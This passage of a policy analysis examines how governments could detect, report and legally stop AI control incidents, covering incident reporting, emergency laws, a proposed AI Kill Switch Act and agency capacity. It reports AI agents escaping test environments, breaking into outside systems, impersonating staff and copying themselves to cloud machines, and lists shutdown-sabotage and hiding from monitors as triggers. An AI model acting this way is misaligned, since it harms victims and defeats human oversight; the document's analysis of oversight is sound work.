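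The guidance also covers near-misses, which can reveal a weakness before it causes harm. The unauthorised internet access that OpenAI staff noticed in May, about six weeks before the Hugging Face breach, would have counted as at least a near-miss. If OpenAI had reported it, the government could have warned other developers to check their test environments, and Anthropic might have found the faulty internet connection in its tests earlier.

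A single near-miss may mean little, but Hoefer argues that a collection of reports would show which controls keep failing, which safeguards catch the failures, and which alarming behaviours rarely lead to harm. This requires companies to record events in comparable ways. The guidance, as Hoefer summarises it, includes preserving evidence, reconstructing what the agents did, keeping logs that are hard to tamper with, finding the root cause and writing an after-action report. Protecting the logs is especially important when an agent suspected of causing the incident may have had access to them.

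Other practices aim to shorten the delay in detection. Developers should monitor for unexpected activity, test the monitors, and set up a channel for outsiders to report incidents. The guidance also warns against relying only on AI systems to watch other AI systems, according to Johnson. That advice will be hard to follow. Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October that frontier companies rely almost entirely on AI for this monitoring because there is too much data for people to read.

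The agencies "strongly encourage" companies to adopt these practices, but the guidance creates no penalty for ignoring them. Hoefer writes that the White House's Super Intelligence Force is firmer about notification and has put Emil Michael, one of its co-chairs, in charge of designing a process for AI companies to report breaches and other incidents. The technical standards are also unfinished. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which summarises a meeting of more than 400 people, lists areas for future work that include evidence collection, information sharing and the division of responsibilities.

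### From report to action

Laws address delays in reporting more than delays in responding. As The Future Society puts it, "Reporting is not response", and no federal plan sets out what should happen once an AI system reaches a dangerous level of capability. A report also has to reach someone who can act on it.

Where a developer sends its report can also be a problem. When OpenAI finally told the Australian government about the Medicare portal, it emailed a general public inbox, according to Fischer and Presta. In California, ordinary incident reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which already deals with fires and earthquakes. But if there is an imminent danger to life, SB 53 requires the developer to notify whichever authority is appropriate to the incident. The developer would have to decide which authority that is during the emergency, perhaps before it knew whether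 it was dealing with a malfunction, a theft or an attack.

Responding to a failure also includes finding out what went wrong. GovAI criticises current reporting regimes because they do not reliably lead to an independent investigation. OpenAI chose to let outsiders examine the Hugging Face breach, but the EU's rules did not oblige it to accept an independent external investigation. The limited scope of the outsiders' investigations left important questions open.

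### Would companies tell the truth?

A useful report explains what failed, when the company found out, what its engineers knew and which safeguards were missing. Hoefer points out that the same facts could help a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor establish what the company knew and when. Company lawyers therefore have good reason to make reports short and vague, or to argue that an event was not significant enough to report.

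An example with invented numbers shows how strong this incentive can be. Suppose a company finds an incident that nobody else has noticed. Reporting it would cost $10 million in fines, claims and lost business. Staying silent would cost $50 million if the truth came out, but the chance of that is only 10%, so the expected cost of silence is $5 million, half the cost of reporting. A government could make silence the more expensive choice by cutting the cost of reporting below $5 million, raising the cost of being caught above $100 million, or raising the chance of discovery above 20%.

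Liability protection makes reporting less risky for companies. SB 53 already exempts incident reports from California's public records law, which keeps them from journalists and competitors but still lets the state use them. A stronger protection would bar regulators or courts from using the report as evidence but let them establish the same facts from logs and witnesses. The strongest would excuse the company from penalties for the incident itself.

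Critics of immunity object that a company that can escape punishment by filing a report has less reason to spend money on preventing the incident. This objection is weaker where the law already deters little, as in American criminal law. The main federal hacking law requires proof of intentional unauthorised access, which is hard to show when an AI agent acted by itself, as Fischer and Presta explain. Shielding companies from regulators' fines would therefore remove fairly little deterrence in the United States, but more in Europe, where the fines are larger. Shielding them from victims' lawsuits would be harder to justify, because organisations such as Hugging Face would have to pay for damage that someone else's model had caused.

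For half a century, aviation has had a compromise in which pilots, controllers and others report close calls confidentially through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and NASA set it up in 1976. In December 1974 a TWA airliner had crashed into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an approach instruction. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly escaped, and United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

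The reports go to NASA, which cannot punish anyone and removes identifying details before sharing the lessons. A pilot who reports a violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or a suspended licence, even if the FAA learns of the violation in another way. This protection encourages people to admit to close calls, but it does not cover accidents, crimes, deliberate violations or pilots with a recent violation on record. A separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents and publishes its findings, although federal law keeps its conclusions about the cause out of lawsuits for damages.

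An AI version of aviation's reporting system could protect companies that promptly report near-misses, and withdraw the protection if they had hidden evidence or ignored earlier warnings. This would fit GovAI's recommendations, which Hoefer summarises as extending reporting to near-misses and encouraging companies to report early and frankly. Anonymity would be much harder to copy. The aviation system receives roughly 100,000 reports a year from a very large workforce, but so few companies train frontier models that anyone in the industry could probably guess which one had reported an unusual escape. AI companies also have fears that a regulator can't remove, because they worry about customers, investors and competitors, whereas a pilot worries about losing a licence.

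Companies may tell each other more than they tell a government. Several frontier developers have a voluntary agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, but the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found that it was unclear how they use it. Such an agreement could help another developer fix the same weakness, but an emergency agency would not necessarily learn that anything was wrong.

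Some organisations have disclosed failures without any legal protection. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) describes an October test in which the evaluation firm Trajectory Labs gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents attacked the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, and impersonated its staff. Both organisations published detailed accounts on the same day in November, and Trajectory Labs described its own failures of oversight. Neely attributes this openness to the certainty that the other party would publish. In the invented example above, that certainty would raise the chance of discovery from 10% to nearly 100%, and a company would lose far more by staying silent than by disclosing. This pressure is absent when the victim hasn't noticed anything, as in most of Anthropic's intrusions.

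At a leaders' meeting on 28 October, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international pilot scheme for reporting AI incidents, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). He wanted lessons from serious incidents to reach other countries and companies, unlike United's warning, which did not reach TWA. If a government's own law requires no reports, a shared scheme would also give it another way to learn of a failure that began abroad.

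## Who would have the legal authority to act?

A government needs legal authority to respond to an AI failure. A basic order would require a company to stop using the model to answer requests from people or other software, and to preserve the evidence, including the model's weights and the logs of what it did. The order could go to the developer or, if the model runs on rented computers, to the cloud company.

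### The American export order of June 2026

The United States has already used export controls to take frontier models offline. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring an export licence before any foreign national, including the company's own staff, could use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models in any country. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign, so it switched the models off for everyone. They stayed off for 18 days, until the department withdrew the controls.

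The government could move this quickly because export law lets the department send a company a private letter that takes effect at once, without public consultation. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another law firm's analysis, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a power to set temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other covers goods that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

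Both grounds depend on treating the use of a model as an export. The *Harvard Law Review*'s *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers this a stretch, because a user gets an answer but never receives the weights or the source code. The department itself concluded in published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that the law did not already cover it. On 23 June a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

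Even if the courts accepted this use of export law, it would help in few emergencies. American users lost access to the models only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreign users, and a company that checked nationality could have kept serving them. If a model in an American data centre were damaging American hospitals, there might be no export to control. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, adds that such controls could lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

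### What the general emergency laws cover

The President also has emergency laws that predate modern AI.

| Law | When it applies | What it allows | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Emergencies Act (1976) | The President declares a national emergency | Activates powers in other laws, which the President must name | Contains no power over companies itself |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act, or IEEPA (1977) | A grave threat comes wholly or largely from abroad | Blocking transactions and property in which foreigners have an interest | Does not fit a purely domestic failure |
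| Defense Production Act (1950) | National defence requires it, including the protection of critical infrastructure | Putting government orders first, allocating goods and services, demanding information | Meant for getting things made, not for stopping them |
| Stafford Act (1988) | A disaster or emergency, usually at a governor's request | Federal money, staff and supplies | No power to order a company to stop |
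| Section 706 of the Communications Act (1934) | War or the threat of war for wired networks; any national emergency for radio | Closing or taking over communications facilities | Cuts connections but does not switch off a model |

IEEPA would be most useful if a foreign company or government were running the model on rented American machines, because the President could block the rental as a foreign transaction. It would be much weaker against an American developer. According to the *Harvard Law Review* essay, IEEPA exempts "informational materials", a category that might include a model's answers. The closest emergency declaration under IEEPA, from 2019, covers foreign technology coming into the United States, not American technology going out.

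In 2023 the Biden administration issued an order that used the Defense Production Act's information powers to make developers report on their most powerful models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A government could use the same powers to demand logs and test results. Stopping a model would take a more creative reading of the law. The Commerce Department's rules under the Act let it direct a company not to do something, so officials could tell a company to stop running a model by arguing that its processors were needed for emergency work. A court might not accept that argument if the real purpose was to switch off the model.

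Section 706 of the Communications Act appears to come closest to a power to shut down an AI system, but it allows wired facilities to be closed only during war or the threat of war, and data centres communicate mainly through cables. A malfunction would not meet that test, although an attack by a foreign state might. Disconnecting a data centre would also cut off its other customers, and the model could keep running inside.

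The second half of the order, preserving the evidence, is easier. Under the Stored Communications Act of 1986, a government body can require a communications or remote computing provider to keep records for 90 days while it seeks a court order, and can then renew the request. It doesn't need an emergency or a judge's approval to do this. Congress wrote the law with customers' emails and files in mind, so it fits a cloud company holding a customer's data better than a developer holding its own test logs.

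Prosecutors could also ask a judge for a warrant to seize a machine, but they would have to show probable cause that it contained evidence of a crime or had been used in one. Showing this is simple if a person stole the model but harder if the model acted by itself, because the main federal hacking law requires intent.

The government has much clearer authority over its own computers. CISA can order civilian federal agencies to stop using a product, and in early 2024 it gave them 48 hours to disconnect Ivanti's vulnerable remote-access devices. It could do the same with an AI model, but the order would not bind a hospital, a bank or the developer.

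The White House's Super Intelligence Force has no statutory authority to fill these gaps. It can coordinate the agencies, but any binding order to a company would require a power that Congress had given the President or one of those agencies.

### Proposals for a shutdown power

The most detailed proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it two days after OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face breach. Under the bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), could order a developer to stop running a model, cut off users' access to it or shut it down completely. The developer would have to preserve the model's weights and activity records, warn users and confirm that it had complied. CISA would then verify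 this, by inspection if necessary.

The Secretary could give this order after any of four events:

- The AI sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- Its unintended behaviour kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage.
- It hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

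None of these counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face breach began inside such a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered the incident that drew attention to it. Arguably the exemption would not apply, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and an agent that has reached the internet is no longer in one. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and a company's lawyers would rely on that phrase.

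The bill would also fail if an unreleased model copied itself to rented cloud computers. It covers only companies that offer the AI system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Read literally, the revenue test could exclude a system released this year, although CISA could change the definition by rule. The Secretary could not send the order to a cloud company that had unknowingly rented machines to the copy, unless that company also met the bill's tests.

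Other proposals are less developed. In September, senators were negotiating a draft bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). On 19 November, the office of Representative Sara Jacobs announced an outline of a planned law, the SAFE AI Act, which would include an emergency power to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger" (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

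California may act sooner. On 18 November the state published recommendations that would let it order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and require companies to have verified procedures for carrying one out. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) also proposes a power to cap the use of AI to design its own successors. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all headquartered in California, so a state order could reach much of the American industry. Governor Newsom leaves office in January, and his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to pursue legislation then, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

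None of these proposals had become law by the end of November. The AI Kill Switch Act was still with the House Homeland Security Committee, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January. Lieu wants a vote before then. He will join the House Democratic leadership in January, so he would be well placed to reintroduce the bill.

### Vague triggers, abuse and seizure

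The Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a blog post for risk managers, argues that neither California's "emergency" standard nor the SAFE AI Act's "serious and immediate danger" standard sets out what evidence would justify action. Officials would have to decide under pressure, and a company could not know in advance what would get its model switched off. The AI Kill Switch Act is more specific, but its fourth trigger is so broad that a coding assistant might count as pursuing an unintended goal if it turned off a permission check to finish a job.

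A precise trigger can also delay action too long. If the law required ten deaths, officials could not act until the tenth. A better trigger would list conditions that an engineer can check, such as an unauthorised copy of the weights on an outside machine, and let officials impose limited measures on that evidence alone. A full shutdown could require a further finding about the likely harm. The AI Kill Switch Act moves in this direction by requiring a "proportionate" response and directing CISA to consider a range of measures, from slowing a model down to switching users to an earlier version.

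The export order also shows why people worry about abuse. The administration had already put Anthropic on a national security blacklist after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to *US blocks Anthropic AI exports over security fears* (2026), a Reuters report published in Pakistan Today. Anthropic said the weakness officials had found was minor and that other companies' models could do the same things. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the weakness could make the model usable as a cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix it. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, objected that the government reviewed the model before launch, then had it disabled within 24 hours of another company's complaint.

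The letter was secret and set no general standard, so outsiders could not tell whether the government was punishing Anthropic. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* argues that without broader safety rules, the department may have to use private, one-off directives of this kind. Without a new emergency power, officials could therefore still order shutdowns, but they would have to improvise them from laws with fewer safeguards.

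A few days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the government to have the power to block a model if an outside assessment found unacceptable risks. Rozenshtein reports that Amodei also wanted protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". An article in War on the Rocks proposes creating a new agency by statute, with its own emergency remedies and safeguards against capture by the companies it reviews.

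Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and report each order to Congress. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Asking for reconsideration would not suspend the order, which is reasonable in an emergency because a company could otherwise keep a dangerous model running by objecting. But the bill doesn't limit how long an order can last. If orders expired after a week unless a judge renewed them, officials would have time to act, and it would be harder to use the power as a lasting punishment.

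The bill's fines would put real pressure on smaller companies. Defying an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day, or about two weeks' revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold.

A shutdown order does not transfer ownership, and the AI Kill Switch Act would leave the weights with the developer. Critics may also fear that a shutdown power would lead to the government seizing AI companies, but American law already makes outright seizure difficult. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman had no authority to seize the country's steel mills during a labour dispute, even though the Korean War was under way. Congress let the Defense Production Act's power to requisition property lapse the following year. If Congress wanted officials to run a model themselves, perhaps to study it, it could require a separate court order and compensation for the company.

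### The United Kingdom

British emergency law is much broader than any of the American statutes. Under Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers can make temporary regulations that do almost anything an Act of Parliament could do, including requisitioning or confiscating property. Ministers could use them to order a company in Britain to stop serving a model and to preserve its records.

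The Act allows regulations only in an emergency, which it defines as a threat of serious damage to human welfare or the environment in at least one region of the United Kingdom, or a threat of serious damage to the country's security from war or terrorism. Human welfare includes life, health, communication systems, and supplies of money, food and energy. The emergency must have happened, be happening or be about to happen. Existing law must be too slow or too weak to rely on. The regulations must be urgent, necessary and proportionate, and apply only where they are needed.

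An AI model disabling the payment system would meet these tests, but one copying itself to rented machines without doing any damage might not. Ministers would have to argue that serious damage was about to occur, probably before anyone knew what the copy was doing. The Act is a last resort, and an AI emergency might be easiest to contain before it met the tests. These limits may explain why the Centre for Long-Term Resilience concluded in 2025 that the government lacked the powers it needed, even though the Act is so broad.

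British governments have been reluctant to use the Civil Contingencies Act. In March 2020 ministers responded to covid-19 by taking a new Coronavirus Act through Parliament in less than a week instead of invoking the existing one. A fast-moving AI failure would leave no time to pass a new law.

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025, would narrow the gap. As introduced, it would regulate large data centres and let ministers direct regulated companies to act against threats to national security. This could help officials reach the machines running a model. But the bill concerns the security of networks and essential services, and contains no general power over AI developers.

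The Civil Contingencies Act offers a good model for limiting emergency power. Emergency regulations made under it lapse after seven days unless both Houses of Parliament approve them, and after 30 days even with approval, although ministers can make new ones. The regulations cannot ban strikes, alter the Human Rights Act or create an offence punishable by more than three months in prison. An AI shutdown law could copy the time limits but allow action at an earlier stage.

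### The European Union

Outside China, the European Commission has the clearest legal powers over frontier models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act against companies that supply general-purpose models in the EU. Through the AI Office, it can demand documents and require access to a model to test it. It can ask a company to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a company that refuses.

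These are the powers of a product regulator, and they are slow. The Commission must normally give the company at least ten working days to respond before taking a measure, although it can skip this step in urgent cases. Withdrawing a model from the market only stops the company from offering it in Europe. The company could still run the model elsewhere, such as in Texas, and the withdrawal would not affect an escaped copy.

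The Act's research exemption might prevent the Commission from acting on a failure during testing. It covers research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market. Lawyers who favour a broad reading can cite this wording and the Act's preamble, which indicates that a model used purely for internal processes usually does not count as being on the market. On this reading, the Commission could do nothing about an unreleased model that broke into a hospital's computer systems from its developer's test network.

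There are good arguments for reading the exemption more narrowly. The Act requires companies to assess and reduce serious risks that arise from the "development" of their most powerful models, as well as from their sale and use. The code of practice treats a model's escape from the company as a reportable breach, which would make little sense if the law did not apply before release. The exemption also does not cover "testing in real world conditions". An agent that attacks a real company is acting in the real world, but the Act defines such testing in terms of planned trials, and the break-ins of 2026 were not planned.

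The narrower reading is more convincing for a developer that already sells powerful models in Europe, because its safety duties are already in force. It is weaker for a company whose first model is still unreleased. A court may have to decide, and the Commission's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic could produce the first test case. The Commission could settle the matter sooner by proposing an amendment that ends the exemption as soon as a model affects anyone outside the company.

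Emergency powers in Europe belong mainly to national governments. EU cybersecurity law lets national authorities order large cloud and data-centre companies to take steps to prevent or remedy a security incident, which could include disconnecting a machine. For a cloud company with customers across Europe, the authority in charge is normally the one in the country where the company has its main EU office, which could be far from both the machines and the victims.

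### China

China's government is the most likely of the four to have the legal authority to act. Its National Emergency Response Plan puts AI security incidents under the general system for emergencies. China's emergency law grades most disasters on four levels, from "general" to "particularly major". Higher levels of government respond to more severe disasters, and the central authorities lead the response to the worst ones.

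This settles in advance who takes charge, which is still an open question in Washington and London. The law also lets officials close premises, control sources of danger and requisition property. Under cybersecurity law, they can restrict communications in an affected region with the approval of the State Council, China's cabinet. Operators of critical networks must report relatively serious cybersecurity incidents within an hour.

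China's emergency grades suit floods and industrial accidents better than AI failures. Officials usually set them by counting deaths, injuries and financial losses. All three could be zero in the first hours of an AI failure, so an escaped model might rank below a factory fire. The grade would have to depend partly on what the model could do next. Wide emergency powers also increase the risk of abuse, because a Chinese company has little realistic chance of getting a court to overturn an emergency order.

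### When the developer is abroad

A government can normally enforce its orders only on its own territory. Suppose an American developer's model copies itself to a data centre in Finland and attacks hospitals in Britain. The United States can order the developer to help, and Finland can order the data centre to disconnect the machines. Britain can give neither order, but it can tell British internet companies to block the attacking addresses. The model might then move to new ones.

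Britain would have to ask for help, and formal requests for legal assistance often take months. Under the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime (2001), members can ask each other to preserve computer data quickly, and they run contact points that answer at any hour. The convention does not similarly require members to shut down a computer. China and Russia are not members.

A shutdown ordered in one country can also disrupt others. The order to Anthropic cut off users worldwide without warning. Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that Europeans should not see it as a deliberate "kill switch" against them, but a European hospital that relied on the model would still have lost access to it.

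Nuclear safety offers a precedent for requiring countries to warn each other of an accident. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, a power station in Sweden detected the radiation before the Soviet government publicly acknowledged the accident two days later. Five months after the explosion, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It requires a country to notify others "forthwith" of an accident that could send a significant amount of radiation across a border. The country must give the time, place and nature of the accident, followed by any information that would help others protect themselves. Each member names a contact point that is always available, and the International Atomic Energy Agency passes on the warnings.

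An AI convention could copy much of this. A government that learned of an escaped model would have to tell every country that might be affected which model it was, how to recognise its activity and which passwords or software flaws it was using. It would also have to warn them before ordering the shutdown of a widely used model, or immediately afterwards if there was no time. As in the nuclear convention, the duty would apply as soon as harm abroad was likely, even without proof of damage.

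A duty to warn other countries about AI failures would be easier to evade than the duty to report nuclear accidents. Sweden could measure the radiation from Chernobyl, but a country under attack from software may have no way to tell that an AI is responsible or where it came from. Governments would also hesitate to reveal a weakness that an enemy could exploit, and they can pass on only what their own companies tell them. The nuclear convention has no penalties for silence, and an AI version probably wouldn't either. It would still help governments that want to cooperate, because an official who received a warning would already know who was calling and what both countries had agreed to do.

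## Do governments have the technical capacity?

Emergency powers and incident reports help only if officials have the technical capacity to use them. Outsiders can check five parts of that capacity: staff who understand frontier models, access to the models and their logs, computing power, secure channels to developers, and a team on duty at all hours.

If an unreleased model copied itself to rented cloud computers on a Sunday night, someone in government would have to answer the developer's call and confirm that it was genuine. Specialists would need the logs, and a lot of computing power to search them, to learn which passwords the model had read. They might also want to run another copy of the model on isolated machines to see how it reacts when someone tries to stop it.

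### Staff and budgets

| Agency | Mandate | Annual budget | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (US) | Tests models, helps write voluntary standards, deals with industry | $10 million to $11 million | Part of a NIST AI programme with 93 positions |
| CISA (US) | Protects civilian agencies and essential services from cyberattack | About $2.9 billion | About 2,400 |
| AI Security Institute (UK) | Tests models and researches safeguards, with no regulatory powers | About £66 million | More than 100 technical staff |
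| EU AI Office | Supervises suppliers of general-purpose models | Part of the European Commission's budget | More than 125 |

The figures for CISA, the UK institute and the AI Office date from 2025.

CISA has shrunk the most, losing roughly 1,000 of its about 3,400 employees during 2025. GovExec's *Cuts hit CISA, NIST and IRS in Trump's FY27 budget* (2026) reported that the administration wants to cut another $707 million, around a quarter of the agency's budget. These cuts matter for an AI emergency because CISA has the most experience of removing intruders from other organisations' computers.

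ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, put CAISI's funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. If each employee cost $250,000 a year in salary and overheads, 40 employees would use the whole budget, leaving nothing for computers.

The administration has requested an increase in CAISI's funding from $11 million to $28 million for the 2027 fiscal year, which began in October (Gates and Szakal, 2026, *NIST Budget Update*). In its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, NIST also requests 34 more positions in the wider AI programme. The same submission would cut NIST's laboratory funding by about 14%, and its cybersecurity and privacy research from $88 million to $85 million.

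Congress often ignores the administration's budget requests. In NIST's *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), the administration requested $831.9 million for the whole institute. Congress approved more than twice as much, although over a third of the money went to local projects chosen by its members. The proposed increase for CAISI and the proposed cut to CISA are therefore both uncertain.

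CAISI has also struggled to keep a leader. The administration hired and fired one director within days in April 2026. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, has since led CAISI as well. A bill from Representative Jay Obernolte would make CAISI more secure by writing it into law. The bill passed its House committee in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

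Neither the British institute nor the EU AI Office existed before late 2023, so both have grown quickly. The AI Office's staff includes lawyers, economists and administrators, so the number who could interpret a model's logs in a crisis must be well below 125. Its workload increased in August 2026, when it began enforcing the rules for general-purpose models.

### Is Washington weakening its own expertise?

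Federal News Network's *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026), a commentary from October, calls on the government to start rebuilding its expertise now. CISA's losses are the best evidence for this view. The evidence on CAISI is more mixed because its budget may soon more than double.

CAISI has become less open. In August, Congress began asking why CAISI had stopped publishing reports on the safety of certain AI systems. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* described a "knife fight" over AI policy between the Commerce Department, the intelligence agencies and officials close to industry, during which announcements about CAISI's testing disappeared from NIST's website. CAISI still publishes some work, and NIST has since posted the federal guidance on control incidents and a draft guide to measuring how much AI adds to its users' abilities.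 But the recent assessments of individual models on CAISI's news page are mostly of Chinese systems, so the public learns little from them about the American models that CAISI would probably have to explain in an emergency.

Some of the administration's allies also think the government lacks expertise. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports President Trump's agenda, blames pay caps, slow hiring and rules that make recruits sell their investments for this. Its paper *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* proposes a special hiring route for AI experts and a part-time reserve. A reserve would suit emergencies because the government could call on people with current industry experience without matching their salaries all year. It would need a rule for reservists whose employer had caused the emergency.

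The administration's answer is to work with industry. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the official description of CAISI's mandate, makes CAISI the companies' main point of contact in government and directs it to reach voluntary testing agreements with them. The AI Action Plan, as quoted by Raunak and Cihon, also directs NIST to work with AI and cybersecurity companies when adding AI to standards and response frameworks.

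There is a good practical case for this approach. The developers built the models, employ most of the people who understand them and already hold the logs. A government laboratory that tried to duplicate this would cost a lot and probably still lag behind. Officials also fear that heavy regulation would slow a technology they consider vital to the economy and to competition with China.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, accepts much of this but argues in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025) that companies lack both the national security expertise and the commercial incentive to manage these risks for the country. It also expects companies to share less information voluntarily as openness becomes more expensive for them. In September, President Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing", but according to ABC News, his administration has not said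 how it will check that they comply.

CNAS has the stronger argument on emergencies. Partnership works while a company wants help, but officials need their own experts when the company is wrong about the cause or has a reason to play down the danger. Anthropic's first diagnosis of its models' break-ins was sincere, but the company still had to revise it within weeks.

A newer concern is independence. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally. Supporters think this could bring the centre more influence and money. It could also speed up decisions in a crisis. Critics worry that officials could soften or suppress findings to please the industry, and the public might then doubt CAISI when it said a model was safe to switch back on.

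### Access, computers and night shifts

CAISI can download a Chinese open-weight model without permission, but it needs the developer's cooperation to get access to a closed model, and its access to unreleased American models depends on voluntary agreements. The UK institute also relies on cooperation, whereas the EU AI Office can demand access by law. Access arranged for testing may not be enough in an emergency, because testers mostly need to put questions to a model, while investigators need records of what it has already done.

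There can be too many of those records for people to read. Anthropic's widened search for break-ins covered about 481 million records. A person reading one every ten seconds, for eight hours a day and 220 days a year, would need about 760 years. Governments would have to use AI to search logs on this scale, and they would need a model they trusted and computers to run it on. The America First Policy Institute says that shortages of computing power cleared for classified work already delay or end government AI projects. Britain's institute can use public supercomputers. A government without secure machines of its own might have to study a suspect model on the developer's network, where that model could have tampered with the evidence.

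Ordinary incident-response training does not fully prepare staff to respond to AI failures. Japan AISI points out that existing frameworks do not adequately address systems that act for reasons nobody can observe.

A secure channel lets a developer and the right official reach each other quickly and verify each other's identity. Email would be a poor choice if an AI agent had stolen an employee's password, because the agent could read messages or send false ones. CAISI is supposed to be industry's main contact, yet in October Anthropic dealt separately with the State Department, the Philadelphia police and the White House's Super Intelligence Force. A tested telephone number and a named deputy at each company would cost almost nothing.

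Filling one position around the clock takes at least five people, because a week has 168 hours and staff take holidays and fall sick. Keeping a model specialist, a security engineer and someone who knows the cloud companies on duty at all times would therefore take about 15 people, more than a third of the 40 that CAISI could afford in the example above. CAISI's mandate also does not mention incident response. It would be cheaper to put a few model specialists on call at CISA, which already runs a 24-hour operations centre.

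### What the main assessments found

CNAS reviewed the government's existing arrangements and the AI Action Plan for gaps. It judged that the government needs three capacities: awareness of what AI can do, the ability to change policy quickly, and the ability to contain an incident. The Action Plan began to address all three but did not settle who would have the authority and money to carry it out.

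The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) recommended that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation lead US agencies on AI risk, but a year later the Super Intelligence Force coordinates them instead. CNAS also called for AI companies to help update the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's response playbooks and for a formal review after each incident. CNAS relied on expert judgement, so its report is more useful for identifying missing arrangements than for measuring how well existing ones would work.

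*Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a cross-country study published in November 2026, used a more systematic method. A team led by Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) checked public records from 24 countries against 130 yes-or-no questions, grouped into 22 indicators. They gave each country one of five grades, from S (the best) to D, on every indicator. The World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation, published the study, and contributors included experts from companies such as Alibaba Cloud and Huawei.

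For incident response, the study asked six questions:

- Does an emergency plan cover AI?
- Do agencies have explicit arrangements for coordinating with one another?
- Have officials held an exercise with an AI scenario since 2024?
- Have they handled a real AI incident since 2024?
- Has anyone published a review, an investigation or a list of improvements afterwards?
- Do records show that systems recovered, or that somebody checked the repairs?

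About 40% of the countries earned an S or an A, which Qiao and colleagues treat as "relatively stable arrangements". Around two-thirds earned one of these grades for monitoring risks, but only about a quarter did for reporting incidents and near-misses. Governments seem to be better at monitoring risks than at preparing to respond when something goes wrong.

The 40% figure probably overstates how prepared governments are. A country could earn an A with a written plan, a coordination agreement and a single exercise. None of the 130 questions covers whether the government has enough computing power or whether anyone can be reached at night. On the other hand, the researchers recorded a "no" whenever they found no public evidence, so they may have missed secret preparations. They also stopped collecting evidence on 31 August 2026, before the American guidance on control incidents came out.

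### Which gaps have closed since 2024?

Wasil and colleagues examined American preparedness in 2024 and made ten recommendations, several of them about getting information from companies. In their loss-of-control scenario, some of the developer's employees see the danger but don't know whom to tell or whether anyone would take them seriously. The table compares six of the recommendations with the situation in December 2026.

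| Recommendation in 2024 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Government auditors inside AI companies | Partly met: outside evaluators work there, but at the companies' invitation |
| An AI emergency response unit | Partly met: the Super Intelligence Force coordinates agencies but is not an operational unit |
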